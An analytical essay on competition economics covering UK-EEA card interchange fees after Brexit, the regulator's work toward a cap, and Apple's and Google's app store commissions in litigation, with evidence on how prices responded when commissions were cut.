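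Merchants' banks, which pay the interchange fee first, had little reason to fight the increase because every bank faced it and none could win customers by avoiding it. They passed on about 95% of the increase, 80% immediately and another 15% later. We would expect such high pass-through when merchants' banks compete with each other, and it is little evidence of how much the networks compete. The UK Supreme Court had made a related point in 2020, when it held that interchange sets a minimum for merchants' fees that bargaining cannot lower.

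### Why Mastercard followed Visa up

For six months Mastercard charged British merchants 0.2% and 0.3% on these payments while Visa charged about five times as much. Unlike in most markets, the lower fee brought Mastercard no extra business from merchants, because they already accepted both cards. It also gave European banks, which receive the interchange, a reason to issue Visa cards instead.

The Payment Systems Regulator concluded that each network stood to lose more from banks switching to its rival than from merchants moving abroad to avoid the fee. Wang found a similar imbalance in America, where rewards for shoppers win a network more business than low fees for shops. Lowering the fee between the UK and Europe would have hurt a network even if its rival had done nothing. Both networks could therefore arrive at the same high fee without an agreement, and without the fear of retaliation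 for undercutting that features in the usual account of strategic pricing.

Neither network could show that it had assessed costs or merchants' interests before choosing the new rates. The regulator also found no sign that banks had spent the extra money on preventing fraud or improving the service. British banks, which receive the matching fee when their customers buy from EEA merchants, said they did not consider this income separately when they decided on rewards and investment. Their statements are limited evidence of how the fees affected spending, because a bank that plans its card business as a whole may still spend more when its total income rises. The statements also don't cover the fees that British merchants pay, which go to EEA banks.

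The regulator estimated that British businesses paid £150 million to £200 million a year more in interchange fees in 2022 and 2023 than they would have at the old rates. Fees rose by 0.95 percentage points on debit and 1.2 on credit, so the estimate implies annual sales of roughly £13 billion to £21 billion.

### Where 1.15% and 1.5% came from

Visa and Mastercard took the new rates from commitments they had made in 2019 to the European Commission, which was investigating them. They had promised to charge no more than 1.15% and 1.5% when someone with a card from outside the EEA bought online from an EEA merchant, and no more than 0.2% and 0.3% for purchases in shops. After Brexit the networks applied this whole schedule to Britain, which is why fees rose online but stayed the same in shops. They converged on rates the industry already knew, as banks did when they settled on 7% for IPOs.

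The Payment Systems Regulator objected that the Commission had worked out the online rates for circumstances unlike Britain's. The Commission had compared cards with expensive bank transfers to and from countries outside the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), a zone of standardised euro transfers. Britain stayed in SEPA when it left the EU, so a British merchant's alternative to cards is a cheaper transfer. The 2019 rates were also upper limits, so the networks could have charged less.

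Comparisons with other countries do not show whether the new rates are too high. Interchange on some foreign cards in New Zealand reaches 2.4%, but those fees are also uncapped, and the networks may have the same power over merchants there. Switzerland is a closer match because, like the UK, it belongs to SEPA but not to the EEA. In July 2025, Visa agreed with the Swiss competition authority to lower its fees on payments by EEA cardholders in Switzerland.

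### What a card payment is worth to a merchant

Economists have tried to measure directly whether a card fee exceeds the value of the service. In the merchant indifference test, which Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole published in 2011, a hypothetical tourist stands at the till with both a card and enough cash to pay. The tourist will buy either way and will never come back. If the merchant would rather have the cash, the card fee is too high.

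Merchants normally accept cards partly because they fear losing customers to rivals. The tourist will buy with or without a card, so the merchant's only benefit from accepting one is the convenience of the card payment itself.

The interchange rate at which the merchant does not mind either way is

i* = (a − m)/v

where v is the value of the sale, a is the merchant's cost of taking the money by the other method, and m is the cost of taking it by card before interchange. Both are marginal costs. Suppose that a £100 online order costs the merchant 80p to process by bank transfer and 50p by card before interchange. The merchant is then indifferent at an interchange fee of 30p, or 0.3%. At 1.15% the card payment costs £1.65, more than twice as much as the transfer.

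A fee at this level also leads shoppers to use cards only when it is worth it for both sides. *Market review of UK-EEA cross-border interchange fees* (Payment Systems Regulator, 2025) gives an example. Paying by card is worth 4 to the shopper and 3 to the merchant, and it costs 5 on the shopper's side and 1 on the merchant's. The card is worth using because the benefits total 7 and the costs 6, but a shopper who had to pay the full 5 would choose another method. The merchant gains 2. If the merchant pays that 2 as interchange and the shopper's bank passes it on, the shopper's cost drops to 3 and the shopper uses the card.

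If the card is worth only 2 to the shopper, the combined benefit to shopper and merchant is 5, less than the total cost of the payment. A shopper charged 3 to use the card will rightly pay another way. But if interchange were 5, enough to cover everything the shopper's bank spends, the shopper would use the card anyway. The merchant would lose 3 on the payment but accept it for fear of losing the sale.

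The test measures value to the merchant and ignores what the payment costs the shopper's bank, so a fee that meets the test may still be very profitable, and one that fails may still be below the bank's cost. The example also assumes that the bank passes the fee on to the shopper. If the bank keeps part of the money, the best fee is lower than the test suggests. Studies of the American debit cap disagree widely about how much banks pass on. One found that banks recovered 90% of their lost interchange from customers, and another found 14%.

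### The dispute over the comparator

Visa and Mastercard replied that the old caps of 0.2% and 0.3% were too low because the European Commission's version of the merchant indifference test was flawed. The criticism has some basis. The Commission surveyed only large merchants who volunteered, in ten countries. Its results changed depending on which costs it treated as fixed, and it described the work as a first attempt. But the Commission used the same test to arrive at the 1.15% and 1.5% fees that the networks adopted, which paid their banks five times as much as the old caps.

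The result depends heavily on what one compares the card with. In a shop, the natural comparison is cash, whose cost does not depend on card fees. Cash is impractical for buying from a foreign website, and the prices of most online alternatives follow card fees. PayPal raised its fee on payments between Britain and the EEA from 0.5% to 1.29%, citing the increase in interchange among its reasons. A test that compared cards with PayPal would therefore use an effect of the card fee as evidence that the fee was reasonable. A comparison with American Express would have a similar problem, because the company lowered its merchant fees in Australia and New Zealand after regulators there capped its rivals' fees.

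The Payment Systems Regulator therefore proposes to compare cards only with payments funded by SEPA transfers. Visa objects that shoppers rarely use these payments for such purchases, and Mastercard's advisers add that they lack the consumer protection cards provide. The regulator answers that this protection benefits the shopper, while the test concerns the merchant, and that earlier versions of the test used cash, which also lacks this protection. Visa's objection is harder to dismiss, because a merchant cannot save money with a payment method its customers will not use. However, the regulator had earlier examined the alternatives using the data and much of the method from Visa's own study, and still found the new fees too high.

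The regulator accepts that the test cannot produce one exact number. It plans to weigh the result against banks' incentives to invest in their card services and against how a cap would affect rival payment methods.

### The networks' own fees

Visa and Mastercard earn their own money by charging banks scheme fees for taking part in the network and processing fees for handling each transaction. In *Market review of card scheme and processing fees*, the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) found that the core fees charged to merchants' banks rose by at least 25% in real terms between 2017 and 2023, measured as a share of the value of payments. British businesses were paying at least £170 million a year more than they had seven years earlier.

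Visa and Mastercard compete strongly for the banks that issue cards but only weakly for merchants' banks. Card-issuing banks invite the two networks to bid against each other, and some receive incentives worth more than the core fees they pay. Merchants' banks have to offer both networks or face what one bank called "critical and existential losses", and they rarely get discounts. They usually pass the fees on to merchants in full. Some of the largest merchants' banks said they had to buy extra services from the networks to understand their bills, and several had bought services by accident.

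The 25% increase would be weak evidence of market power if the networks' costs had risen as much. The regulator could not check whether they had, because it had no reliable figures for the networks' costs in Britain. It found little evidence that the networks set new fees by analysing costs, but a firm's costs can rise even if it does not link them to particular fees.

The regulator also compared the networks' profit margins with those of similar companies in more competitive markets, which were 12% to 18% between 2018 and 2023. Its estimates for Visa were well above that range, as was the upper end of its estimates for Mastercard. The networks said the market was competitive. The regulator called the margins consistent with weak competition but drew no firm conclusion about profits in Britain, because the networks do not report separate results for their British businesses and the sets of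 figures differed widely.

Better bookkeeping alone would not remove the difficulty, because a card network uses the same software, data centres and brand in many countries, and there is no single correct way to divide their cost. Suppose a network earns £100 million in Britain, has £30 million of purely British costs and spends £500 million on things all countries share. Britain accounts for 5% of its payments worldwide but 11% of its revenue. If the accountants split the shared costs in proportion to the number of payments, Britain's share is £25 million and its margin is 45%. If they split them in proportion to revenue, Britain's share is £55 million and its margin is 15%, well within the normal range.

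Dividing shared costs among countries by revenue makes unusually high fees look less profitable than they are, because a country with high fees brings in more revenue per payment and so is assigned more of the costs. Even a well-measured margin would not show economic profit, because it leaves out the return on capital.

### The fight over a cap

In 2023 the regulator provisionally proposed a temporary cap that would return the cross-border fees to 0.2% and 0.3%, according to FF News' *PSR Provisionally Proposes to Cap Cross-Border Interchange Fees*. A permanent cap would follow once the regulator had worked out the right level. Visa, Mastercard and Revolut, a financial technology company that issues cards, challenged the regulator's power to cap the fees. The regulator abandoned the temporary cap in October 2025, while the case was still undecided. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Decision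 not to proceed with interim cap on cross-border interchange fees* (2025) explains that finishing the analysis first would be more effective.

The High Court ruled for the Payment Systems Regulator on 15 January 2026 (FStech, *Visa, Mastercard and Revolut lose challenge to PSR's cross-border card fee cap*, 2026). The judgment confirmed that the regulator may cap these fees and left it to work out their level. The regulator then surveyed merchants about what different kinds of payment cost them, with answers due by 16 August. By early December it had not set a cap, and the online rates remained at 1.15% and 1.5%. British businesses are also seeking more than £700 million in compensation through a collective action over fees charged after Brexit (Law360, *Visa, Mastercard Face £700M Claim Over Brexit Fee Hikes*).

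The Payment Systems Regulator has chosen milder measures for the networks' own fees. In July 2026, in *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2026), it ordered Visa and Mastercard to keep better records of how they set prices, starting in November 2026. From July 2027 they must also give merchants' banks enough information to match each fee billed to the payments that triggered it. Fees that bring in less than £250,000 a year are exempt from some of the requirements. Visa complained that the regulator had relied on a selection of negative comments, while Mastercard did not object to the transparency rules in principle.

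Neither order limits what the networks can charge. The British Retail Consortium, a trade association, argues in *What to expect this year* (2026) that transparency will not fix such a concentrated market, and it also wants caps on these fees.

The regulator has since acted to fill the gap in its profit figures. *U.K. Regulator Requires Mastercard, Visa to File Financial Reports* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026) reports that both networks will have to file annual accounts for their British card businesses. The first set will cover 2024 to 2026 and is due on 1 December 2027.

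## The 30% app store commission as evidence in court

Apple's standard commission has been 30% since its App Store opened in July 2008. It applied at first to paid apps and, from 2009, also to purchases inside apps, such as game levels and subscriptions. For years Apple banned rival iPhone app stores by contract and required most sellers of digital goods to use its payment system. Judges in America and Britain have had to decide whether similar fees at other stores show that Apple's is normal. They also had estimates of what the store earns, whereas Britain's payments regulator could not get reliable estimates for the card networks.

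### Apple's comparison with other stores

*Apple's App Store and Other Digital Marketplaces* (Borck, Caminade and von Wartburg, 2020) collects the published commissions of a wide range of online marketplaces. Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, produced the study with Apple's support.

| Marketplace | Commission in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Samsung app stores | 30% |
| Chinese Android app stores | often 50% or more |
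| Xbox, PlayStation and Nintendo game stores | 30% |
| Steam (PC games) | 30%, falling to 20% on a game's sales above $50 million |
| Epic Games Store (PC games) | 12% |
| Audible (audiobooks) | 60% to 75% |
| Uber and Lyft | about 20% to 25% |
| Airbnb, VRBO and Booking.com | 14% to 20% |

Borck and colleagues conclude that Apple's rate is similar to those of other app stores and that developers keep a much larger share of each sale than they would through physical shops. Their list summarizes published prices fairly, but they do not compare in detail what each marketplace provides for its commission.

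The comparison includes BlackBerry World, the Nokia Store, the Windows Phone Store and Handango, which all charged at least 30% before they closed. This partly supports Apple's case, because a store with few users has little power over developers. But because developers go where the customers are, such a store also has little to gain from a lower commission and may as well charge the customary rate.

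### Why the benchmark may be circular

Suppose the competitive commission is 15%, and two companies each control the only practical way to sell apps for their own phones. Both charge 30%, and each defends its fee by pointing to the other's. Critics say roughly this about Apple and Google. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2022 that Google's store handled over 90% of app downloads on the devices that compete with Apple's, and that large developers considered it essential to be in both stores.

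Google's commission is itself in dispute. Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim* reports that a court approved Google's settlement with British developers in September 2026. Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial* reports that a separate claim for more than £1 billion went to trial in London the following month. Neither case has established that Google's fee was too high, but a fee this heavily disputed cannot prove that Apple's is competitive.

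The stores may also have copied one another. Apple halved its commission on subscriptions older than a year in 2016, and Google matched the cut in 2017. In January 2021, Apple halved the rate for developers with up to $1 million in annual app revenue, and Google introduced a similar discount that year. Firms match price cuts both when they compete and when they follow a leader. If nine stores copied their rate from one other store, the ten matching rates together provide little more evidence than a single rate would.

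Some of the marketplaces sell a different service. The 30% that food delivery companies charge restaurants covers a courier, and restaurants that deliver their own food pay roughly 15% to 23%. Published rates can also differ from what sellers pay. Samsung's standard rate is 30%, but it agreed to charge Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, 12%.

### Why Apple was not a monopolist in Epic v. Apple

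Epic sued Apple in 2020, after Apple blocked *Fortnite* for letting players pay Epic directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in September 2021 that Apple had chosen the 30% rate without analysing what the store would cost to run. She accepted an expert's estimate that the store's operating margin exceeded 75%. She agreed that Apple deserved payment for the valuable technology it provided to developers, but found that it had not justified the 30% rate.

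These findings were not enough to prove that Apple was a monopolist. Epic argued that the relevant market was iPhone app distribution, which Apple controlled completely, while Apple argued that it was all digital video games. The judge chose a market in between, mobile game transactions, where Apple had a 55% share. She found no evidence of barriers to entry, lower output or less innovation in that market. American antitrust law does not forbid high prices in themselves, so a large share and a high margin alone could not decide the case.

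An appeals court held in 2023 that the trial judge's mistakes in defining the market did not change the result, because Epic had failed to prove its own definition. American courts require evidence that customers did not knowingly accept an app store's restrictions when they bought the phone before treating one brand's store as a separate market, and Epic had not supplied that evidence.

Epic did win under Californian law. The judge ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about ways to pay outside the app. A court later found that Apple had defied this order, and the US Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to review that finding, according to Constantin (2026) in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*.

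### How the British tribunal defined the market

Rachael Kent, an academic, sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million British iPhone and iPad users. In *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled against Apple on every main issue.

The tribunal began with the hypothetical monopolist test, under which a proposed market is wide enough if a firm that controlled all of it could profitably raise its price by 5% to 10%. If too many customers would leave, the market must be defined more widely. The test fails when the price is already a monopoly price. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would reduce its profit, so the test will wrongly suggest that customers have good alternatives. Lawyers call this error the Cellophane fallacy, after an American case about the wrapping material.

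The increase therefore has to start from the competitive price, which the tribunal first had to estimate. It considered three possible rates: 12%, the commission of the Epic Games Store and Microsoft's store for PC games; 15.1%, from a model by Kent's economist, Hal Singer; and 20%, Steam's rate for its largest sellers.

| Assumed competitive rate | After a 10% increase | Gap to Apple's 30% |
|---|---|---|
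| 12% | 13.2% | 16.8 points |
| 15.1% | 16.6% | 13.4 points |
| 20% | 22% | 8 points |

Apple called this reasoning circular. Its barrister argued that the same logic would make Steam a monopolist in a market of its own if Steam charged 20% where its rivals charged 15%. Singer accepted that the test might imply this and said one would then have to look at other evidence. Apple also pointed out that prices vary widely in ordinary markets, such as sports shoes.

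The Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed that the method can become circular when the estimate of the competitive price assumes market power. It relied instead on what other stores charged, and thought quality differences were highly unlikely to explain even the 8-point gap with Steam. It put the competitive commission at roughly 12% to 20%. Singer's model played little part in this estimate because Apple had raised technical objections that Singer could not fully answer.

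Apple argued that competition for phone buyers limited its commission, because people would avoid a phone with expensive apps. But in a survey for the CMA, only 10% of Apple device users called app prices an important factor in choosing a device. Apple's economist, Lorin Hitt, suggested that the few users who spend heavily on apps might give prices more weight, but he offered no evidence. The tribunal concluded that iPhone app distribution and payment for purchases inside apps were separate markets, and that Apple was dominant in both.

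### Steam, Epic and Microsoft as comparators

Steam was once the only significant online store for PC games and charged every developer 30%. Epic opened its store in 2018 with a 12% commission. Steam introduced lower rates for its best-selling games, and in 2021 Microsoft cut its commission on PC games from 30% to 12%. The tribunal saw this as a useful indication of what would happen if Apple faced rivals.

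One weakness in this evidence is that Epic's store had still not made a profit by November 2023, so its 12% commission may be too low to last. The tribunal answered that firms in competitive markets often follow different strategies, and some of them lose money. That is true, but a newcomer may accept losses in order to grow, so its loss-making price is limited evidence of what it must charge to survive.

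Steam's 20% may be too high to serve as a competitive benchmark, because Steam had about 75% of the market in 2020 and could well have had market power of its own. The 20% rate also applies only to the part of a game's sales above $50 million. A game with $100 million in sales pays 30% on the first $10 million, 25% on the next $40 million and 20% on the rest, which averages 23%. Singer estimated that Apple's average commission over the period of the claim was 25.2%, which is much closer to that 23% than Apple's headline rate of 30% is to Steam's 20%.

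The tribunal's comparison reverses for small developers. Since 2021, a developer with $500,000 in annual sales has paid Apple 15%, while Steam's standard rate for that developer is 30%. The comparison works best for the largest developers, whose apps account for most app spending.

Microsoft offers the clearest comparison because it charges two rates for the same kind of product. It takes 12% on PC games, which developers can also sell through Steam or Epic, and 30% on Xbox games, which have no rival online store. Some of the 18-point difference may subsidize consoles, if Microsoft sells them at a low price to attract players. Even so, the cost of running a game store does not easily explain the difference.

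The tribunal rejected Google and the other Android stores as comparators because the CMA's findings suggested that Google had market power. It also rejected Roblox, a gaming platform that keeps up to 70% of the revenue from items its users create, because Roblox does not distribute apps and nobody had given direct evidence about how it sets prices.

A store used for comparison is informative if it would lose sellers by charging more. It is more informative if its fee changed when a rival arrived, as Steam's did. The number of stores that charge 30% matters much less, because a store can keep a customary rate even where it has little power. Apple's Mac App Store, for example, charges 30% although Mac developers are free to sell elsewhere.

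### Was the price excessive and unfair?

British law, unlike American law, can make a dominant firm's price illegal in itself. The Competition Appeal Tribunal applied a test from *United Brands*, a 1978 European case. Under that test, a price is unlawful if it is both excessive compared with the cost of the service and unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products.

Measuring the excess was difficult because Apple reports the App Store's results together with those of its other services. An accounting expert, Mr Dudney, divided up revenues and costs and drew up a separate balance sheet for the store, which made it possible to calculate its return on capital as well as its profit margin. The tribunal accepted that both were considerably higher than competitive markets normally allow, and that the gap between price and cost had persisted throughout the nine years of the claim.

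Such a calculation still depends on how one divides shared costs, as it does for card networks. A balance sheet may also understate the value of the software and reputation a company has built up, which makes its return look higher than it is. The case against Apple is stronger because the profit figures and the evidence from PC game stores support the same conclusion and have different weaknesses.

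High profits alone would not have made Apple's commission unlawful, because a firm may earn them by offering something unusually valuable. The tribunal therefore considered what the service was worth to its users, along with Apple's profits, its technology and what comparable platforms charged, and treated no single factor as decisive. It found the commission unfair in itself and unfair compared with what Steam, Microsoft and Epic charged.

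The value of an app store to developers is hard to measure. A developer would pay a great deal to reach iPhone owners, partly because there is no other way to reach them. If a second store opened on the iPhone, the developer would pay less for access to the first, even though the first store's service had not changed.

### One purchase at two commissions

To calculate damages, the tribunal estimated that Apple would have charged 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for payments inside them. Users could claim only for the part of the excess that reached them in higher prices, which it put at 50%. For a £10 purchase, ignoring tax, the figures are:

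| | Paid app | Purchase inside an app |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's commission at 30% | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| Apple's commission at the estimated rate | £1.75 | £1.00 |
| Excess | £1.25 | £2.00 |
| Share that reached the user | 62.5p | £1.00 |
| Share that the developer bore | 62.5p | £1.00 |

A developer on Apple's 15% rate for small businesses pays less than the estimated 17.5% for distribution, so there is no excess on a paid app. On a £10 in-app purchase, the excess is 50p.

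The two rates are rough estimates, and the tribunal did not claim to have found the precise competitive price. English law lets courts estimate damages when exact figures are unavailable, an approach judges call the "broad axe". The next section covers how prices responded when stores lowered their commissions.

### Apple's replies

Apple's main objection is that game stores provide nothing like its technology. Developers use its programming tools, including augmented reality software, and Apple says the commission pays for these as well as for distribution. The tribunal replied that Apple's contracts set a separate fee for the tools, £79 a year in Britain. Apple had also never said how much of the commission was for technology.

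The tribunal's reading of the contract is convincing as law but less so as economics. About 500,000 developers paid the annual fee in 2017, which brought in roughly $50 million worldwide, probably far less than the tools cost Apple. But Apple also earns a return on the tools through iPhone sales, because good apps make the phones more attractive. Epic's prices give a rough idea of what developer tools can cost when sold separately. Epic charges 5% of a game's revenue for Unreal Engine, its software for building games. Adding that to its 12% store commission gives 17%, still far below Apple's 30%.

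Apple set its 30% rate in 2008, when the iPhone was a newcomer among established phones and the store had about 500 apps. Even if 30% was a fair price then, the tribunal thought market conditions in 2008 were too different to be much evidence about the years after 2015. Growth alone could also have made the same fee far more profitable, since customers spent an estimated $72.3 billion in the store in 2020.

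Most apps pay no commission, because they are free, show advertisements or sell things used outside the app, such as taxi rides and meals. According to an earlier Analysis Group study, Apple collected no commission on 85% of the more than $500 billion in sales its store helped generate in 2019. Apple wanted the tribunal to include such sales when calculating its average commission rate. The tribunal refused, because income that a developer earns elsewhere is not a discount on the commission.

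Apple's point is stronger as an argument about costs, because someone has to pay for checking and hosting free apps too. But if developers of paid apps were only covering those costs, the store's overall profit would be about normal. The evidence on profit therefore largely rebuts this argument, provided the experts counted the costs of free apps as costs of the store.

Apple also said that its control over apps and payments protected users from fraud and malicious software. The CMA had found the security systems of Apple and Google "broadly similar", although more Apple devices ran up-to-date software. The tribunal accepted that security was a legitimate aim but found that Apple could pursue it without banning all rivals. For payments, an industry-wide security standard already offered adequate protection.

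### The appeal

An Apple spokesperson said the decision "takes a flawed view" of the app economy, PYMNTS reported. The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025. Apple's objections included the choice of comparators, the treatment of its technology and the estimated rates. The tribunal considered most of the objections disagreements about evidence rather than errors of law.

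Apple then went to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027 (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple allowed UK appeal bid to challenge court loss over App*). The judges will consider at that hearing whether Apple may appeal and, if so, whether it should win.

Kent's lawyers, Hausfeld, put the losses at about £1.5 billion in *UK Competition Appeal Tribunal has unanimously ruled in favour of Dr Kent* (2025). The final sum was still undecided when the Competition Appeal Tribunal issued its order of 27 July 2026, and Apple does not normally have to pay until its appeals end. Developers have a separate claim, which the Tribunal described in June 2026 as relatively strong, partly because of the evidence in Kent's case.

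Kent asked for another £227 million to cover the eleven months between the end of the claim period and the judgment. The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused in July 2026, mainly because courts rarely reopen a final judgment. It added that the comparators' prices had been important to its finding against Apple and could have changed since the trial.

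## What happened when app store commissions fell

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal estimated that developers passed half of Apple's excess commission on to users through higher prices. Apple and Google have lowered several commissions since 2021, and the evidence so far suggests that users gain much less than half of the saving, at least in the first few months. If prices stay the same after a cut, developers rather than users had been bearing the cost of the old commission, which may still have been above the competitive level.

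### What a developer can do with the saving

If a store halves its 30% commission on a $10 app, the developer can keep the extra $1.50, lower the price, or spend it on improving the app.

| | Price | Commission | Spent on the app | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% commission | $10.00 | $3.00 | nothing extra | $7.00 |
| 15%, developer keeps the saving | $10.00 | $1.50 | nothing extra | $8.50 |
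| 15%, buyer gets the saving | $8.24 | $1.24 | nothing extra | $7.00 |
| 15%, developer invests the saving | $10.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $7.00 |

Developers often have little reason to lower the price. Llanes and Madio (2025), in *App Store Competition*, model a developer who sells an app at price p, pays a commission rate a, and earns λ per user from advertising. If each user also costs the developer c to serve, the profit is

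[(1 − a)p + λ − c] × d(p) = (1 − a) × [p − (c − λ)/(1 − a)] × d(p)

where d(p) is the number of buyers at that price. The developer therefore sets the price as if each sale cost (c − λ)/(1 − a). If serving a user costs nothing and the app has no advertising, this is zero at any commission, and the most profitable price stays at $10.

If each user costs $2 more to serve than they bring in from advertising, halving the commission lowers the effective cost of a sale from $2.86 to $2.35, and with straight-line demand the price falls by 25 cents. If advertising instead brings in $1 more than the user costs, the price rises by 13 cents. The higher commission made sales revenue less valuable compared with advertising, so the developer kept the price low to attract more users. Economists call this effect the Edgeworth paradox.

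None of this depends on whether the original 30% commission was competitive, so app prices alone cannot show whether it was. Users may still gain from a lower commission because it could make new apps worth developing. An app that costs $750,000 to develop and sells 100,000 copies at $10 loses $50,000 at a 30% commission but makes $100,000 at 15%.

If a store willingly cuts its commission to 15% for some developers, its marginal cost of serving them is probably below 15%, although it may need to charge other developers more to cover its fixed costs.

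### The 15% rate for small developers

Google introduced its 15% rate for small developers in July 2021, six months after Apple did. Google may have matched Apple's rate to compete for these developers. *Early Evidence on the Effects of Open Mobile In-App Payment Systems* (Chang and Miller, 2025) cites research showing that few apps are available in several stores, though many of the most successful ones are. A store might therefore win a small developer from its rival.

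Legal pressure is the more likely explanation. Epic had sued both companies in 2020, and the discount helped most developers while leaving the full rate on the large ones, who bring in most of the money. A store competing for business usually offers its best terms to its largest sellers, as Steam did when Epic opened a rival PC game store. The discount may also have paid for itself. Chang and Miller cite a model by Bhargava and colleagues in which better terms for small sellers also benefit larger ones, because a platform with more to offer attracts more users.

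Fewer than 5% of these developers' apps became cheaper after Apple lowered its commission, according to *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?* (Choi, 2025), a study Apple paid for.

### South Korea's law on payments

In September 2021, South Korea became the first country to ban app stores from forcing developers to use the stores' own payment systems. Google complied that December and lowered its commission by four percentage points, usually to 26%, for developers who used another system. Apple adopted the same terms in June 2022. Developers also had to pay for the other payment system, so they saved little or nothing by switching.

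Chang and Miller tested whether the change affected the market. They reasoned that if payment systems competed and commissions fell, developers might lower prices or improve their apps, which would bring more installs and revenue. The stores had argued that users might distrust unfamiliar payment systems and buy less. Chang and Miller expected little effect either way, because both the saving and the Korean market were small.

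One study covered 87 apps on Apple's store that were free to download and earned money only from in-app purchases. It compared changes in their installs and revenue in South Korea with changes in the United States, Japan, Germany and France. In the second half of 2022, installs in South Korea rose by 0.2% relative to the other countries, and revenue fell by about 9%. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. A second test, which used 2021 to adjust for seasonal patterns, also found no effect.

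The margins of error are wide enough to include a change in installs of roughly 12% in either direction, and anything from a 22% fall in revenue to a 6% rise. The figures were estimates by Appfigures, an analytics company, and did not show which apps had switched payment systems. Chang and Miller did not measure prices or count new apps. Oregon Consumer Justice, a consumer organisation, supported the research.

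The stores' response is more revealing than the lack of an effect. The law removed a restriction that had protected the commission, and both stores replaced it with a 26% charge that made it pointless for developers to switch to other payment systems. Visa and Mastercard likewise set matching fees after Brexit. Google kept its rate even though ONE store, a rival app store that South Korean phone companies preinstall on their phones, charged 20%.

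### Europe's larger cut

Europe offers a better test because the saving was larger. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. In March 2024, Apple responded by offering developers in the EU optional new terms. For those who kept using Apple's payment system, the commission fell from 30% to 20%, or from 15% to 13% if they already paid the lower rate. Developers also owed €0.50 for each install of an app beyond the first million in a year.

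Choi, an economist at the consultancy Analysis Group, compared prices in the three months before and after developers joined. The data covered about 21,000 products and 41 million transactions. Prices stayed the same for 86% of products, rose for 5% and fell for 9%. Where prices fell, the median cut was only 2.5%. Developers saved an estimated €20.1 million in commissions over the three months.

Some prices would have fallen without the commission cut. For developers who joined in September 2024, Choi ran the same comparison around September 2023, when commissions had not changed. Prices fell for 4% of products then, compared with 7% after the cut. The results were similar over eight months for the developers who had joined first.

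Apple's funding is a reason for caution, but the main finding is plausible because it is based on actual transactions and agrees with the theory for apps that cost little to serve. The study also has no comparison group of developers who stayed on the old terms, and it leaves out prices on developers' own websites, where developers may have passed on some of the savings. Eight months is too short to see whether competition between developers eventually lowers prices. The British tribunal estimated the effect of a lower commission for all developers over nine years, so its figure of half could still be right, though Choi's results make it look high.

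Choi concludes that the savings did not lower prices and emphasises that 86% of the money went to developers outside the EU. Where developers live is irrelevant to whether Apple's fee was excessive. Choi also did not measure whether developers improved their apps. Chang and Miller cite Yu's finding that American music apps with higher revenue received more updates, and simulations by Lu and colleagues in which lower commissions led to more frequent updates.

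Critics of the app stores say that users pay the commission. In *US Consumer Benefits of Unlocking Competition in App Distribution on Smartphones*, Sharma (2026) states that an average commission of about 26% is built into app prices. The paper was published on the website of the Coalition for App Fairness, a developers' lobby group. Choi's evidence contradicts Sharma's claim for most apps, at least in the short run. Sharma also compares the commission with physical retailers' margins of 1% to 5%. If those are profit margins, the comparison is misleading, because an app store pays its costs out of its commission.

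### The commissions now in force

Google's fees fell as its legal fight with Epic turned against it. In March 2026, Google's *A new era for choice and openness* announced lower fees and a worldwide settlement with Epic. The new fees took effect in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area on 30 June. The two companies withdrew their American settlement in July, but Google still listed the new rates in August. Apple replaced its various EU terms with a single schedule on 1 October. Apple (2026) said this resolved its disagreements with the European Commission.

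| | Store's payment system | Other payment system in the app | Link to a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, EU: standard | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| Apple, EU: reduced | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Google: users who installed the app after the change | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Google: users who installed it earlier | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Google: a developer's first $1 million a year | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Google: subscriptions | 15% | 10% | 10% |

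Apple's reduced rates cover small developers, certain partner programmes and subscriptions after their first year. The Google figures in the first column include a 5% charge for its payment system. *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (Feng, 2026) separates this charge from the service fee. Developers who meet Google's quality requirements pay five percentage points less on one-off in-app purchases.

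These cuts are smaller than they look. A small developer who uses Google's payment system still pays the same 15% as in 2021, and a large one still pays 30% on one-off purchases by existing users. Developers who used another payment system in the app already had a four-point discount before June, according to PPC Land's *Google Play developers face 25 percent fee under new structure*. In *Google Play opens up billing options and lowers store fees*, the trade publication mobilegamer.biz expects most large developers who use outside payments to save only around 5%.

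Apple also cut its standard commission in Taiwan from 30% to 26% on 31 October, after talks with the country's competition regulator, as GadgetBond's *Apple cuts App Store commission to 26% in Taiwan* (2026) reports. The 26% in Taiwan and the EU includes payment processing, while the 26% in South Korea did not.

The timing of these cuts is better evidence of market power than the rates themselves. In Taiwan, the commission fell after a regulator intervened, although Apple's costs had not suddenly fallen and no new store had taken its customers. This suggests that Apple had been able to charge more than it needed to. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company under legal pressure may also accept a price too low to cover its fixed costs.

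### When a rival store lowers commissions

Regulators hope that rival stores will eventually make this pressure unnecessary, but Llanes and Madio's model suggests that rivals may not lower commissions at all. In the model, store A comes with the phone, and store B takes some effort to install. Developers can sell in both at no extra cost, and most of their apps earn more from advertising than they cost to serve.

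Suppose a rival store, B, charges a lower commission than the established store, A. Because of the Edgeworth paradox, developers would like to charge slightly more in B than in A. But users with both stores would then buy from A, where developers earn less per sale. Developers therefore charge the same price in both stores, even though no contract requires it. This price coherence gives users no reason to install B, so A can charge the same commission as a monopolist.

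B can attract users by offering something else, such as exclusive content, but commissions may still not fall. If A sets its commission first, B does best by matching it. A lower commission would not bring B more users, because app prices would be the same in both stores, and a higher one would lead developers to send buyers to A. A therefore charges the monopoly commission and B copies it, without any agreement between them.

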